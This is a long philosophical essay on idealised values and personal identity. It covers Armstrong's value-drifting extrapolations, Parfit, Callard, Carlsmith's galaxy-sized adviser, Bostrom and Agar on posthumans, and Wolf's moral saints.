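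Gloor's argument seems to defeat a veto based on ignorance. It doesn't follow that Armstrong 1 must accept whatever he would believe after hearing everything, because the experience might change him instead of informing him. One reader proposed a debate in which Armstrong 7 counts as a valid extrapolation only if he can convince Armstrong 1. Another asked how the AI would distinguish persuasion from brainwashing, since Armstrong 7 might consider hypnosis an ethical way to talk to lesser beings. A debate with honest rules still seems the fairest of these tests, because Armstrong 1 would have to hear the arguments but could remain unconvinced.

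### Many starting points and few endpoints

In the same discussion, Armstrong suggested asking how many endpoints the process has. If people with very different values all arrive at one of a few endpoints, the process has more influence on the result than their values do. Cousin_it remarked that this might also mean morality is objective. Armstrong thought that if ten trillion starting points led to a thousand endpoints, this would rule out a single moral truth and show that the process was flawed.

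With these figures, ten billion starting points would lead to each endpoint on average. Identifying one of ten trillion possibilities takes about 43 yes-or-no questions, but identifying one of a thousand takes only about 10. In that sense, three-quarters of what distinguished people's values at the start would make no difference at the end.

A reader called gjm objected that this need not be a flaw, since many good methods of improvement lead from many starting points to a few satisfactory results. Whether it matters that people lose their differences probably depends on what those differences are. If they were errors about soil, nobody should miss them. But if they included Anna's love of teaching, the endpoint would be hers only in a very weak sense, since she would share it with billions of people who had never cared about the things she did.

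Armstrong's 2015 post *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* explains why reaching an endpoint is poor evidence of success. A person judges whether she should stop using only the moral views she has reached by then, and Armstrong 7 might pass this test easily. Errors also make her more likely to stop too soon. For example, someone who wants both to preserve human cultures and to protect individual freedom will find it hard to balance the two, and her task becomes much easier if she drops one. Nothing in her remaining values is then likely to bring it back.

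The post's remedies include not going too far from the starting point. A reader suggested another, that a person should never resolve an inconsistency in a way that simplifies her morality. This rule might have stopped Armstrong 6, because valuing everything is simpler than valuing some things more than others. But it would also stop some improvements. Another reader pointed out that someone with one moral code for people of his own race and another for everyone else would simplify his morality by treating them all alike.

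Others doubted that there is any endpoint. If people's values are partly an adaptation to their society, they may keep changing for as long as society does. In that case it makes more sense to ask what kind of change we would welcome than where the changes should end.

Armstrong has since raised the same worry about plans to leave important decisions to copies of ourselves who have thought for ten thousand years. He distinguishes thinking that solves a particular problem from thinking that changes the thinker's values. Ten copies of Armstrong could each spend a week on ten theorems with little danger, but the values of a copy who spent ten thousand years thinking about morality would very likely drift.

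The copy could spend its first few years working out how to protect itself. Armstrong expects that he himself would fail at this alone, though having other people there might help. He also notes that nobody would propose locking researchers in a house without internet for ten years and trusting whatever they came up with. People are less critical of the same plan when it involves a simulation, even though living in one would probably be stranger.

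### Whether reflection brings people together

An older and more hopeful view is that reflection leads people towards agreement. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* examines the philosopher Michael Smith's 1994 version of this view. Smith argued that moral argument has tended to produce agreement, which gives us reason to expect that the desires of fully rational people would converge. This inference from history depends on why people came to agree.

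Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, gives reasons to doubt the inference. Some past agreement came from pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president said he had received a revelation, but the US government had long campaigned against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. People also agree about health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support a new hospital. They would disagree much more if technology could give people endless bliss and leave them with hardly any desires.

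The essay compares moral reflection to walking. People who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. If their directions differ by one degree, the gap between them grows from about 17 centimetres to about 1.7 miles. So people's values may be similar now only because nobody has reflected for very long. Forethought expects values to diverge further if people can redesign their own minds and choose between AI advisers with different personalities. It also thinks that people with different starting points and ways of reflecting may end up far apart without anyone making a mistake.

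The comparison assumes that the direction of reflection is at least partly random. If good arguments led everyone the same way, the walkers would come together however far they went. Nobody has watched people reflect for long enough to know whether this happens. But the order in which people learn things seems likely to affect where they go. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that no brain can hold all knowledge, so the AI would have to choose what to tell people and in what order. Someone might care more about others after hearing a hundred heartwarming stories and less after a hundred stories of cruelty, even if every story were true.

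Some disagreements would probably disappear if people could think better. *Bounded Morality* (2026) treats moral reasoning as an attempt to approximate an ideal with limited resources. People can use those resources to distinguish more of the beings and things affected, or to follow the consequences further into the future. Two people with the same values may therefore disagree because one has considered more of those affected and the other has looked further ahead. Armstrong's series could be an extreme case of the first. Almost every version adds to the list of things he cares about, and nobody checks what caring about everything would lead to until Armstrong 7 experiences the results. But this explanation applies to people who share an ideal, and it gives no reason to expect agreement from those who don't.

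A contributor to the online discussion *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* proposed reversing the order, so that an AI would first find out what people have in common now and only then extrapolate it, because agreement becomes harder the further each person is extrapolated. Armstrong could do something similar with his own values. He could first settle how much his altruism matters to him compared with his friends, his work and his own life, and then improve them all together.

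### How much of Armstrong 1 is left

On the biological account, Armstrong 7 is Armstrong if he is the same living animal. To illustrate the psychological account, suppose that each of the six changes keeps 85 per cent of what remains of Armstrong 1's memories, intentions, beliefs, values and traits, and that 50 per cent is enough for strong connectedness.

| Version | Share of Armstrong 1's links that remain |
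|---|---|
| Armstrong 2 | 85% |
| Armstrong 3 | 72% |
| Armstrong 4 | 61% |
| Armstrong 5 | 52% |
| Armstrong 6 | 44% |
| Armstrong 7 | 38% |

The total falls below half at the fifth change, which produces Armstrong 6. But each version keeps 85 per cent of the mind before it, so every neighbouring pair is strongly connected and the chain is unbroken. If the changes have the right kind of cause and nobody has copied him, Armstrong 7 is the same person as Armstrong 1 on the Psychological Criterion. A total as low as Armstrong 7's 38 per cent isn't unusual, since Parfit says that he is not strongly connected to himself twenty years earlier.

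The figures give all links equal weight, although the series mostly changes Armstrong's values. Suppose instead that each change keeps 95 per cent of his memories and other links but only 60 per cent of his values. After six changes he has 74 per cent of the memories and other links and 5 per cent of the values. Overall, 67 per cent of Armstrong 1 remains if values count for a tenth of the total, 39 per cent if they count for half, and 12 per cent if they count for nine-tenths. The total is below half whenever values count for more than about 34 per cent. The chain still holds at every weighting, because each version keeps at least 60 per cent of the one before.

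Parfit gives extra weight to distinctive traits, which has an odd result here. Armstrong 7 is so alarming because he has lost a belief that nearly everyone holds, that people matter more than rocks. Losing such a common belief might therefore make his mind much less like a human one without doing much to make him a different person. He would still be a member of the human species, but his attempt to become more humane would have made him inhumane.

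Parfit thinks that how he should regard a future person depends both on how closely they are connected and on what he thinks of that person's features. He would be glad to lose many links if hypnosis removed his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and all his memories of a wretched life. But if only socialism and Wagner gave his life meaning, becoming someone who cared about neither might be nearly as bad as death. So Armstrong 1 can consistently welcome Armstrong 2 and dread Armstrong 7, even if both are him.

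### The Russian who disowns his later self

Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who does in advance what Armstrong 1 would like to do. He will inherit large estates in several years. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of her husband as "his corrupted later self".

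In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might reasonably refuse. If she had promised to keep cigarettes from him, she could ignore his begging because addiction clouds his judgement. But in this case his judgement is clear, and people can normally release others from promises made to them. She can feel bound only if she made her promise to someone else, the young man she loved, who is no longer there to release her.

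Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this argument proves too much. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away the older man's land, because nobody can bind another person by a promise. The wife has also aged twenty years, and if she has changed as much as he has, she is not the woman who promised. She may not be his wife either, since her marriage vows were promises too. Beck adds that the husband has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories, traits and projects. His wife made her promise to the whole man, so he should still have some right to release her from it.

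Beck's last point seems the strongest. It also fits the calculation above, in which a man could lose nearly all his values and keep three-quarters of everything else. The Russian can reasonably say that he would hate to become a landlord who keeps his land, and he can ask his wife to help prevent it, but declaring that the landlord would be a different person doesn't make it true.

Armstrong 1 is in a better position than the young Russian if the AI only imagines Armstrong 7. The young Russian is trying to overrule his older self, a real landlord with a claim to his estates. An imagined Armstrong 7 owns nothing, and ignoring his advice doesn't wrong him. Armstrong 1 can therefore refuse that advice without claiming that Armstrong 7 would be somebody else. He needs a reason to think that Armstrong 7 is wrong, or at least that an adviser with such values can't speak for him.

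### New values as a person's own achievement

The Russian and Armstrong both treat a loss of present values as something to prevent. If everyone did this, nobody could come to care about something new. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) asks how a person can give herself new values, and adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson. If Anna's new values follow from her old ones, she has only worked out what she already cared about. If they don't follow, they must have come from chance or from outside, so she has not changed herself.

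Callard considers two ways out and rejects both. Anna might approve of a value she lacks, but deciding that she ought to care about farming isn't the same as caring about it. Or she might train herself to care, as people join a gym hoping they will come to enjoy exercise. But someone who joins a gym for her health already values health, so the training serves a value she had at the start. Callard thinks Noggle's later work faces the same dilemma, because he describes a self that either develops by its own internal logic or suffers an intrusion.

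Callard's own answer is that the later self sets the standard. Anna, whom Callard would call an aspirant, has a dim sense that there is something worth loving in farm work, and she tries to see it as a good farmer does. She gets up at five, copies her cousin, pretends to enjoy the work and gradually learns what she was missing. Her present desires cause the change, so nothing acts backwards in time. But whether those desires are well directed depends on the values of the woman she is trying to become.

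Callard illustrates this with two ships. The builders of Theseus's ship replace each rotten plank with a similar one, because the ship has to stay the same. The philosopher Otto Neurath described a boat whose sailors must rebuild it at sea while on board. They can turn a rowing boat into a warship or even an aeroplane. People can't step outside their own character either, but they can become something very different by changing it from within. On this view, even a complete change of values can be a person's own work.

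Callard's account doesn't give Armstrong 7 the authority that Armstrong denied him, even though he is the latest self. An aspirant looks up to the person she is trying to become, and Armstrong 1 was trying to become someone kinder to other people, not someone who would kill them to protect rocks. At most, the account gives Armstrong 2 some authority over Armstrong 1, and Armstrong 3 some authority over Armstrong 2. Armstrong 7 need not have any over Armstrong 1, just as strong connectedness between neighbours doesn't make the first and last versions strongly connected.

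Callard also describes aspiration as learning, and people can fail to learn. A man who spends years in a cult may work hard to adopt its leader's values and succeed, but it would be strange to say he had discovered what matters. So her account is better at explaining how a new value can be a person's own than when she should trust it. It does suggest that Anna should distrust an AI's report that she would come to value something if the report gives her no idea what she would see in it. If the AI said she would come to love farming, she could at least spend a winter with her cousin and find out.

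## A mind enlarged until it can know everything

If an AI reported that Anna would love farming, she could check by spending a winter with her cousin. Joe Carlsmith imagines an adviser he calls galaxy Joe, a version of himself with an optimally designed brain the size of a galaxy. Nobody could check galaxy Joe's reports the way Anna could check the AI's.

He arrives at this creature by taking full information literally. The facts relevant to a person's possible lives include what each life would be like, how it would affect everyone else, and everything that follows logically from the rest. No human memory could hold all this, though philosophers who ask what a fully informed person would want often write as if a few modest changes would be enough, such as a soil report and a vivid imagination. Carlsmith thinks a being that could hold it all would be more like a god, or perhaps a whole collection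 of beings. Even that being might not be free of contradictions, since Cherniak thought a creature with a galaxy's resources could not be sure of finding them all.

Galaxy Joe shows the present Joe his ideal world. It is full of intricate patterns of light, which bounce between microscopic mirrored machines that seem to flow. The machines are computing something Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe can't explain the appeal, though he suggests it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, Galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

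Suppose Joe can create either this world or one in which happy puppies play in the grass. He can see what is good about the puppies, but as he leans towards choosing them, galaxy Joe warns him that he is about to make a very serious mistake. Carlsmith stipulates that Joe would agree if he went through the same changes as galaxy Joe. Joe still has to decide whether those changes would help him see what is valuable or turn him into something as foreign to him as a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

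### How much of galaxy Joe is Joe

Carlsmith grants that such a being might not be him, but he isn't sure why this should matter. Even if Galaxy Joe is a different individual, his wishes could have authority because he is psychologically continuous with Joe. Rosati didn't require the adviser to be the same person either, though she feared it would have no personality.

Continuity is easy to secure when a mind grows without losing anything. Suppose galaxy Joe keeps every memory, belief and desire that Joe has, and adds a trillion new ones for each. Parfit's measure of connectedness counts the connections that survive. All of Joe's do, so galaxy Joe is more closely connected to Joe than Joe will be to himself in an ordinary old age. But only about a trillionth of galaxy Joe's mind comes from Joe. If every item had equal influence, everything that came from Joe would count for less in the decision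 than one vote in an election where everyone on Earth voted.

Armstrong 7 frightened Armstrong because it had lost his old values. Galaxy Joe still has Joe's values, including the fondness for puppies, but they hardly affect what he does. The psychological connection between them may therefore be strong enough for Joe to survive as Galaxy Joe, but too weak for Galaxy Joe's wishes, as an adviser, to count as Joe's own.

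Galaxy Joe may also not be one person. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a region of his brain that thought at human speed would think for more than 1,200 human lifetimes before a message arrived from the far side. By then the regions might disagree about the mirrors, and it is hard to see why they would be one mind rather than a civilisation with a common ancestor.

### Three ways to choose an idealisation

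Joe could face the same kind of choice about whether to read a novel. Suppose he thinks of himself as an altruist, and learns that the novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. It contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic, and full information would presumably include having read it. After reading it, he would say that it had shown him a better way to live, but now he is inclined to call it brainwashing.

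One possible test is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content, as with an orator who can convince people of anything. But people would have loved a different home town if they had grown up there, and few feel brainwashed into loving their own. The test also misses the novel, which works because of its content.

Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the right procedure. The most ambitious is to find one that is right whatever a person thinks of it. Full information is the best candidate. It clearly helps Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. It also seems a natural place to stop, because someone who knows everything has nothing more to learn from the world before deciding.

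Unlike Alfred, most people want several things for their own sake and don't know how to rank them. If the facts Joe has now don't settle whether he should care more about happiness or achievement, it is unclear why more facts would. A theorist could add other requirements, such as empathy or deciding when calm. But each of these rests on a judgement about which states of mind to trust, and no fact about the world shows that calm people, rather than excited ones, want the right things.

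Joe could instead use whatever procedure he favours now. This makes the result more clearly his own, but he may be torn between several procedures. He can't settle the matter by using the best one, because he would already need to know which one that is. Some people would also choose badly. A man might favour a procedure that fixed his religious beliefs and kept him from learning anything that could disturb them. If his present attitudes settle which procedure is right, he can't be mistaken about it. Yet people want to be able to criticise their own procedures, for instance when they discover that one would make them give up something they love.

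The remaining option is to let the man's idealised, better-informed attitudes choose the procedure, which is circular unless we can first say how to idealise him. If the only test of a procedure is whether the person it produces approves of it, almost any procedure will pass. Someone who brainwashed Joe into caring only about paperclips could easily make him grateful for it too. If we use another procedure to check the first, that one needs checking as well. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years while another ten check every step, and then wonders why there shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years.

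Some idealisations can still be better than others. Perhaps sensible procedures mostly give similar results. Even if they don't, Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be fairly sure that doing either would be a mistake. But their agreement may not extend nearly as far as the mirrors and the puppies.

### Choosing without an authority

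Carlsmith concludes that a person must partly create her own values. Someone who always tries to do what her idealised self would do treats that self much as a believer in objective values treats the moral truth, as an external standard she has to match. That standard can't guide her if she ever becomes fully informed. On this view, she should do what a fully informed person in her position would do, but she is that person and hasn't decided yet. At some point she has to make a choice that sets a standard instead of following one, and Carlsmith expects that she will have to make such choices all along the way.

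A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self could turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend can simply reject that self. Even if the friend would become like Voldemort under conditions he now considers ideal, that is one more fact about him, and he has to choose how to respond to it.

This explains why Joe is free to choose the puppies, but not how he could choose them well. Callard's dilemma about self-creation applies here too. If Joe's choice follows from his present values, it creates nothing, and if it follows from nothing, it might as well be a coin toss. Carlsmith admits he has no finished answer, but points out that the chooser isn't indifferent, as he would be between two identical objects. That is true, but people making a terrible mistake aren't indifferent either, so it doesn't show how Joe could choose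 well.

His own practice may be more helpful than the theory. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and has endless patience, but is not much cleverer than he is. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen, partly because he understands what the ghost is. He can also imagine the ghost copying itself, redesigning its mind and founding a civilisation. As its members become harder to understand, he trusts their values less, even though they know more and more.

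### Growing up into a posthuman

Galaxy Joe is an extreme case of what Bostrom (2008) calls a posthuman. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* lists three central capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking (which includes appreciating things like music and humour), and enjoying life and responding to it with fitting emotions. A posthuman goes far beyond the present human limit in at least one of them, so a woman who was as fit at 170 as she had been at 30 would be posthuman even if she were still forgetful.

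Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. He imagines a person whose changes start small. Her bad knee gets better, she remembers names when she needs them, she hears more in music and she watches less television. By her 170th birthday, she plays games that combine dance, humour and faculties nobody has today, and she and her friends use a language that grew out of English to discuss thoughts no present human could have.

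He can't say what such a life would be like. But the range of lives open to posthumans is far larger than ours, and he sees no reason to suppose that all the best ones lie in the small part we can reach. The larger range presumably also includes lives worse than any human has had, so this is a better argument for exploring posthuman lives than for committing to one.

Even if a posthuman life is good, becoming posthuman might not be good for the person who does it. Bostrom gives the example of Bloggs, who agrees that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than he has. If Bloggs's mind gradually turned into Haydn's, he would lose his memories, goals, skills and personality, and there might be no Bloggs left to benefit. Bostrom thinks a person could become posthuman and keep much of this. Her identity is safest if:

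- the change adds or improves capacities without removing old ones;
- it happens gradually;
- she freely chooses each step;
- she can still use her old capacities from time to time;
- she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires;
- she keeps many of her relationships;
- the change fits the story of her life.

He doesn't insist on the whole list, because nobody applies such a strict standard to emigration or religious conversion. Galaxy Joe could satisfy most of it. He would find it hardest to keep his relationships, unless his friends grew too, and his life story would include long stretches that the original Joe could not understand.

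Walter Glannon argued that nobody could remain the same person for 200 years, because memories and plans do not extend that far. Bostrom replies that he can easily think of projects that would take him centuries, and that people could improve their memories along with their health. He also doubts that the shock of a longer life would make anyone cease to exist. A prisoner who expects to die tomorrow may be stunned by a pardon that gives him forty more years, multiplying his remaining life by 14,610, but he survives the shock.

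In his main argument, Bostrom compares becoming posthuman to growing up. An infant turns into an adult with far greater abilities and different emotions. If a person's identity can persist through that much change, the infant survives growing up, and an adult could survive an equally large change. If it can't, the infant doesn't survive, but then losing one's identity in this way is no misfortune, since nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up.

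The comparison is weaker on the strict account, because an infant has no marriage, career or favourite novelist to lose. Bostrom partly allows for this, accepting that it may be bad for Bloggs to become posthuman if his wife doesn't want him to and he is so devoted to her that he would never act against her deepest wishes. Bostrom regards this as a special case and thinks posthumans could keep most of their commitments, often more reliably than before, which assumes they would still want to.

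### Agar's case for staying as we are

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *Humanity's End*, rejects radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far beyond their present limits. He accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps them within or close to those limits. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, gives Agar's examples of the limits: Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed, and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997.

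Agar holds that some experiences are valuable for members of one species but not another, and that humans should judge enhancement by human values. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) says that being a posthuman, or even a chimpanzee, is not objectively inferior, but he thinks becoming either would be bad for him, given what he cares about. People love Jane Austen's novels for what they reveal about human beings. A posthuman might find the novels worthless, but Agar sees no reason for a reader who loves them to agree.

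This also lets Agar answer the comparison with growing up. Parents rightly stop an eight-year-old from marrying or joining the army, because the adult she becomes will be a better judge. He argues that she can't reject that adult's authority because, like most children, she wants to grow up. Adults who don't expect to become posthuman have no such reason to defer to a posthuman judge, but Agar accepts that those who do expect it would have to. His argument therefore applies less to people who long to change than to those who are content to stay as they are.

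Agar isn't satisfied by making the change gradual, since we should try to prevent dementia even when it comes on gradually. The comparison shows that a series of small steps can end badly, as Armstrong's did. But dementia takes abilities away, whereas Bostrom wants people to keep theirs. He and Agar disagree about whether a posthuman would still enjoy using the old abilities. Bostrom says that someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg may still enjoy a folk song. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, sides with Agar, remarking that few humans take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair, as chimpanzees do. But many people like having their hair brushed, and neither analogy is much of a guide to what a posthuman would enjoy, since nobody has ever met one.

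Several of Agar's other warnings are equally hard to test. He doubts that human memory could hold an identity together for more than two hundred years. He also compares radical enhancement to the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people's minds but leave their memories, and the victims feel much better for it. A sceptical review of his 2014 book *Truly Human Enhancement*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replies that enhancement might strengthen memory instead, and that one guess is as good as the other. A change of values can also look like an alien invasion to people who are merely attached to the old ones. The reviewer says that Romans may have seen the early Christians as brainwashed, and that white segregationists in the American South may have seen civil rights campaigners the same way.

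Blackford takes the change of values more seriously. Someone who undergoes radical enhancement may later approve of a decision that was wrong by her earlier standards. People already face this problem when they have children or join the army, and they manage because their present values include some willingness to change. But a medical student can watch doctors at work, while nobody has yet been through radical enhancement. In Callard's terms, the student aspires to something, whereas the first posthuman would be more like a young American who goes to Europe to "find herself", and at much greater risk.

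Blackford therefore recommends reaching radical enhancement through a series of moderate enhancements, with time to assess each one. This seems the best reply to Agar, because at every stage some people would already have taken the latest step and could describe it. It gives less support to galaxy Joe's authority, because the present Joe has to judge the final result before he has taken any of the steps.

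### Human by descent or by capacity

Agar also expects radical enhancement to produce beings who are not biologically human. He uses a common definition of a species as a group whose members can breed with each other but not with outsiders, and he thinks enhanced and unenhanced people would probably stop having children together. Blackford answers that the barrier would be mostly psychological. People who never aged might tend to marry each other, as rich people in Hollywood do, but this wouldn't cut them off entirely from the human population. Bronstein notes that the definition could become obsolete if most reproduction took place in a petri dish.

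David Hull denied that any trait or capacity makes someone human. In *A Matter of Individuality*, he treated a species as a historical entity with a particular place in space and time, rather than a class open to anything with the right features. On this view, if an animal exactly like an extinct pterodactyl evolved from different ancestors, it would belong to a new species. Hull applied the view to people in his 1986 essay *On Human Nature*. He didn't want human rights to depend on a trait that all humans happen to share for now, and he couldn't see why people had to be essentially the same to have rights.

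Humans are essentially rational animals, according to a view that goes back at least to Aristotle. Enhancement is compatible with being human on this view because, as Bostrom observes, a posthuman could develop and use her reason as well as any human. The result is different if being human also requires typical human limits, such as forgetting things and being surprised by one's own feelings. Galaxy Joe would reason exceptionally well, so he would meet the first standard if he were still an animal, but he would have few of these limits.

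Some philosophers think Hull went too far. In *Plea for human nature*, Machery defends a modest notion of human nature that is compatible with evolutionary biology: the traits that humans tend to have because of how their species evolved. These traits describe what humans are usually like but don't determine who is human. Devitt (2018), in *Historical Biological Essentialism*, disagrees with Hull more directly. He argues that an organism belongs to its species partly because of something inside it, whereas most philosophers of biology think membership depends only on the organism's history.

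### The enlarged brain, the copy and the imagined adviser

Suppose surgeons enlarge Joe's brain a little every year. By Hull's standard he remains human, because the surgery doesn't change his ancestry, and operations on one man don't create a new species. Devitt would probably agree unless the surgeons also rewrote Joe's genes. But Joe would stop having a typical human mind long before his brain was the size of a galaxy.

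On the biological account of persistence, he would also still be Joe for as long as the animal lived. Once the machinery had outgrown his body, however, we would need to know whether it was part of the animal or only attached to it, as a hearing aid is. If it was only attached, Joe would be a small animal somewhere inside galaxy Joe, and galaxy Joe's opinion of the mirrors might not be Joe's.

Suppose somebody scans Joe's brain and runs an exact copy of his mind on a computer. The copy forgets names, worries about its friends and likes puppies. It has a typical human mind, but it has no parents and no place in the network of human reproduction. By Hull's standard it isn't human, just as the new pterodactyl wouldn't belong to the old species. It isn't human on Devitt's view either, because it has no genes. The copy may descend from Joe in the way a manuscript descends from the one a scribe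 copied, but that isn't the kind of descent that holds a species together.

If Joe survives the scan, the copy isn't Joe on either the biological account or Parfit's criterion. If the scan destroys his body, he could live on in the computer under the wider versions of Parfit's criterion. Agar warns that the most dramatic ways of improving our minds could kill us, and a scan that destroys the body may be the clearest example. If computers can't be conscious, such a scan would end Joe's life and leave a program that his friends mistook for him.

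An imagined adviser has no actual ancestry, but a theorist can stipulate one. If galaxy Joe grew from the same fertilised egg as Joe and reached his size by small steps, he is human by descent in the story. The theorist can instead leave out the history and consult whichever galaxy-sized mind is most similar to Joe. Carlsmith is suspicious of this, and compares it to asking whether he would be rotten if he were an egg. Without a history, nothing determines the adviser's species.

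Settling whether the enlarged mind is still human would not give it any authority as an adviser. Carlsmith asks whether an owner who is thinking of having a dog called Fido put down should consult a version of Fido with a brain the size of a galaxy. If that creature had grown out of Fido by small steps, it would still be a dog by Hull's standard, but the owner would do better to ask a vet whether the actual Fido was in pain.

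## The morally perfect person, on earth and in heaven

People have long tried to become morally perfect with ordinary brains. Anna could try it on the farm, but she would have to get rid of her temper, her impatience with slow pupils and every other moral fault. The philosopher Susan Wolf doubted that anyone who succeeded would have much of a personality left.

### Wolf's two saints

In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) defines a moral saint as a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. Concern for other people's welfare must dominate such a person's life, and Wolf imagines two ways this might happen. The Loving Saint finds his own happiness in making others happy, so he helps them gladly. The Rational Saint wants what most people want but gives it up out of duty, and feels the loss.

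The two would behave in much the same way, both patient, even-tempered and slow to judge. Neither could learn the oboe or read Victorian novels, because he could always spend the time feeding the hungry. Lack of time is only a practical obstacle, but some traits conflict with sainthood more directly. A saint has to look for the best in everyone, and sarcasm involves some resignation about people's vices. Wolf therefore thinks a saint could not laugh at a Marx Brothers film with a good conscience.

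A concert pianist also gives up a great deal, but nobody thinks she lacks a self. Wolf explains that one of the pianist's desires is stronger than her others, while the desire to be as morally good as possible ranks above a person's other desires and absorbs or demotes them. She wonders whether a Loving Saint who cancels his fishing trip without regret ever really loved fishing. The Rational Saint does love it, so she suspects that he gives it up out of self-hatred or a morbid fear of damnation. Sainthood therefore seems to require "the lack or the denial of the existence of an identifiable, personal self". Frankfurt would have to call the Loving Saint wholehearted, so a person can apparently be wholehearted yet have very little character.

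A saint might keep some interests by luck. If his golf brings in donations for Oxfam, he can enjoy the game, but he must be ready to give it up when the donations stop. Wolf thinks this condition spoils the attachment. A utilitarian saint values his roses as a contribution to the general happiness and would exchange them for anything that contributed more, while someone who loves roses for their beauty might refuse.

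Wolf accepts that Mother Teresa was morally better than most people, but denies that moral goodness is the only standard for deciding what kind of person to be. She says that someone "may be perfectly wonderful without being perfectly moral". She also quotes George Orwell's suspicion that some saints had never felt much temptation to be human beings, where he was presumably using "human beings" in a sense other than the biological one.

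None of this suggests that Anna would cease to exist if she became a saint. She would be the same animal and would remember the same pupils. But her friends would have difficulty telling her from any other saint. Wolf allows that one saint may be jollier or more athletic than another, but they would all care most about the same thing.

### Saints who keep a piano

Real saints do not seem interchangeable. Adams (1984) points out in *Saints* that Francis of Assisi was more eccentric than bland, and that Gandhi offended many people by being very truthful instead of very nice. The doctor and missionary Albert Schweitzer kept a piano in Africa and played it even before he realised that practising would help him raise money. He could probably have done something morally better with some of that time, but nobody thinks this disqualifies him as a saint.

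Adams traces Wolf's gloomy picture to her definition, which equates being as morally worthy as possible with always doing the morally best action. Adams thinks they are different, since we don't usually say that only an imperfect person would take a nap when she could be examining her conscience. He regards sainthood as essentially religious. Saints let God's love work through them and share God's interests, which include beauty as well as morality. They have time for unnecessary things because they trust that divine goodness is enough for every need. Someone like Bach could be a saint in this sense, though Adams doubts that a saint could have painted most of Edvard Munch's pictures.

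This changes Wolf's definition more than it answers her, as Adams more or less admits. He says his saints are not exactly moral saints in her sense, and he agrees that morality is too narrow to deserve a person's whole devotion. He calls such devotion idolatry, while she finds it oppressive.

In *What Moral Saints Look Like*, Carbonell (2009) tries to answer Wolf without appealing to religion. Her example is Paul Farmer, an American doctor who built a clinic in rural Haiti and treated thousands of its poorest patients. He took no salary, slept at most four hours a night and hiked for hours to visit people in their huts. He was also funny and often cynical. When a patient paid him with milk in a dirty bottle, he thanked her warmly in Creole, then joked to his biographer in English that he couldn't wait to drink it. He said one of his two speeches in Cuba would be about "why life sucks".

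Carbonell thinks Wolf's saint is tiresome because he cares about morality as such. Farmer, by contrast, cared about tuberculosis and the people who had it. If asked about his plans for the day, he would have said he was going to see patients, not that he was going to do morally good things. Carbonell adds that Wolf's saint would defeat his own purpose, because he would waste time working out which action was best and years without pleasure would wear him out. If he were sensible enough to avoid this, he would allow himself some hobbies and be less dull.

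Wolf partly foresaw the argument about hobbies. She says a utilitarian saint may allow himself some pleasures but must keep checking whether they are still worth the time. She also accepts that a person can be truly passionate about a concrete goal, even a moral one, which makes Farmer more like the pianist than like her saint. Farmer did not always do the most good he could. He once spent hundreds of dollars on vitamin shakes for one malnourished man, and he read *People* magazine in airports.

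Carbonell keeps Wolf's requirement that concern for others dominate the saint's life, but drops the requirement that every action be the best possible. Her example shows that someone can meet the first requirement and still have plenty of character. This suggests that Anna could become a much better person and keep her character. If idealisation must remove every moral shortcoming, whether she would keep it depends on whether reading a magazine counts as a shortcoming.

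### Wishing a friend to become a god

In Book VIII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks whether people really wish their friends the greatest goods, such as becoming gods. He says that friends can grow far apart in virtue or wealth and remain friends, with no exact limit, but that a god is too far above us for friendship. He concludes that if we wish a friend well for his own sake, the friend must remain the sort of being he is. We therefore wish him the greatest goods he can have as a human being, though perhaps not all of them, since everyone wishes good things most of all for himself.

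On one reading, the trouble with the wish is that the person who makes it would be worse off if it came true. If Anna became a goddess, her cousin would lose her company, so he might reasonably prefer her to have good soil and a long life. This fits Aristotle's remark that friends are themselves goods, but it also makes the cousin sound rather selfish, as if he would hold her back to keep her.

Other readers think the problem is what the friend would lose by becoming a god. Martha Nussbaum takes Aristotle to mean that being human is part of what a person is, so nobody can become a god and survive. The cousin's wish would then do Anna no good, because Anna would be gone and some goddess would have the benefits. This reading better explains why Aristotle mentions wishing things for the friend's own sake.

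He makes a similar point in Book IX, where he says that nobody would choose to have every good thing on condition of becoming someone else, since even now a god possesses the good. He probably means that the god's perfect happiness does Anna no good, and that the happiness of somebody who had replaced her would do her just as little. Bostrom's Bloggs, who slowly turns into Haydn, has the same problem.

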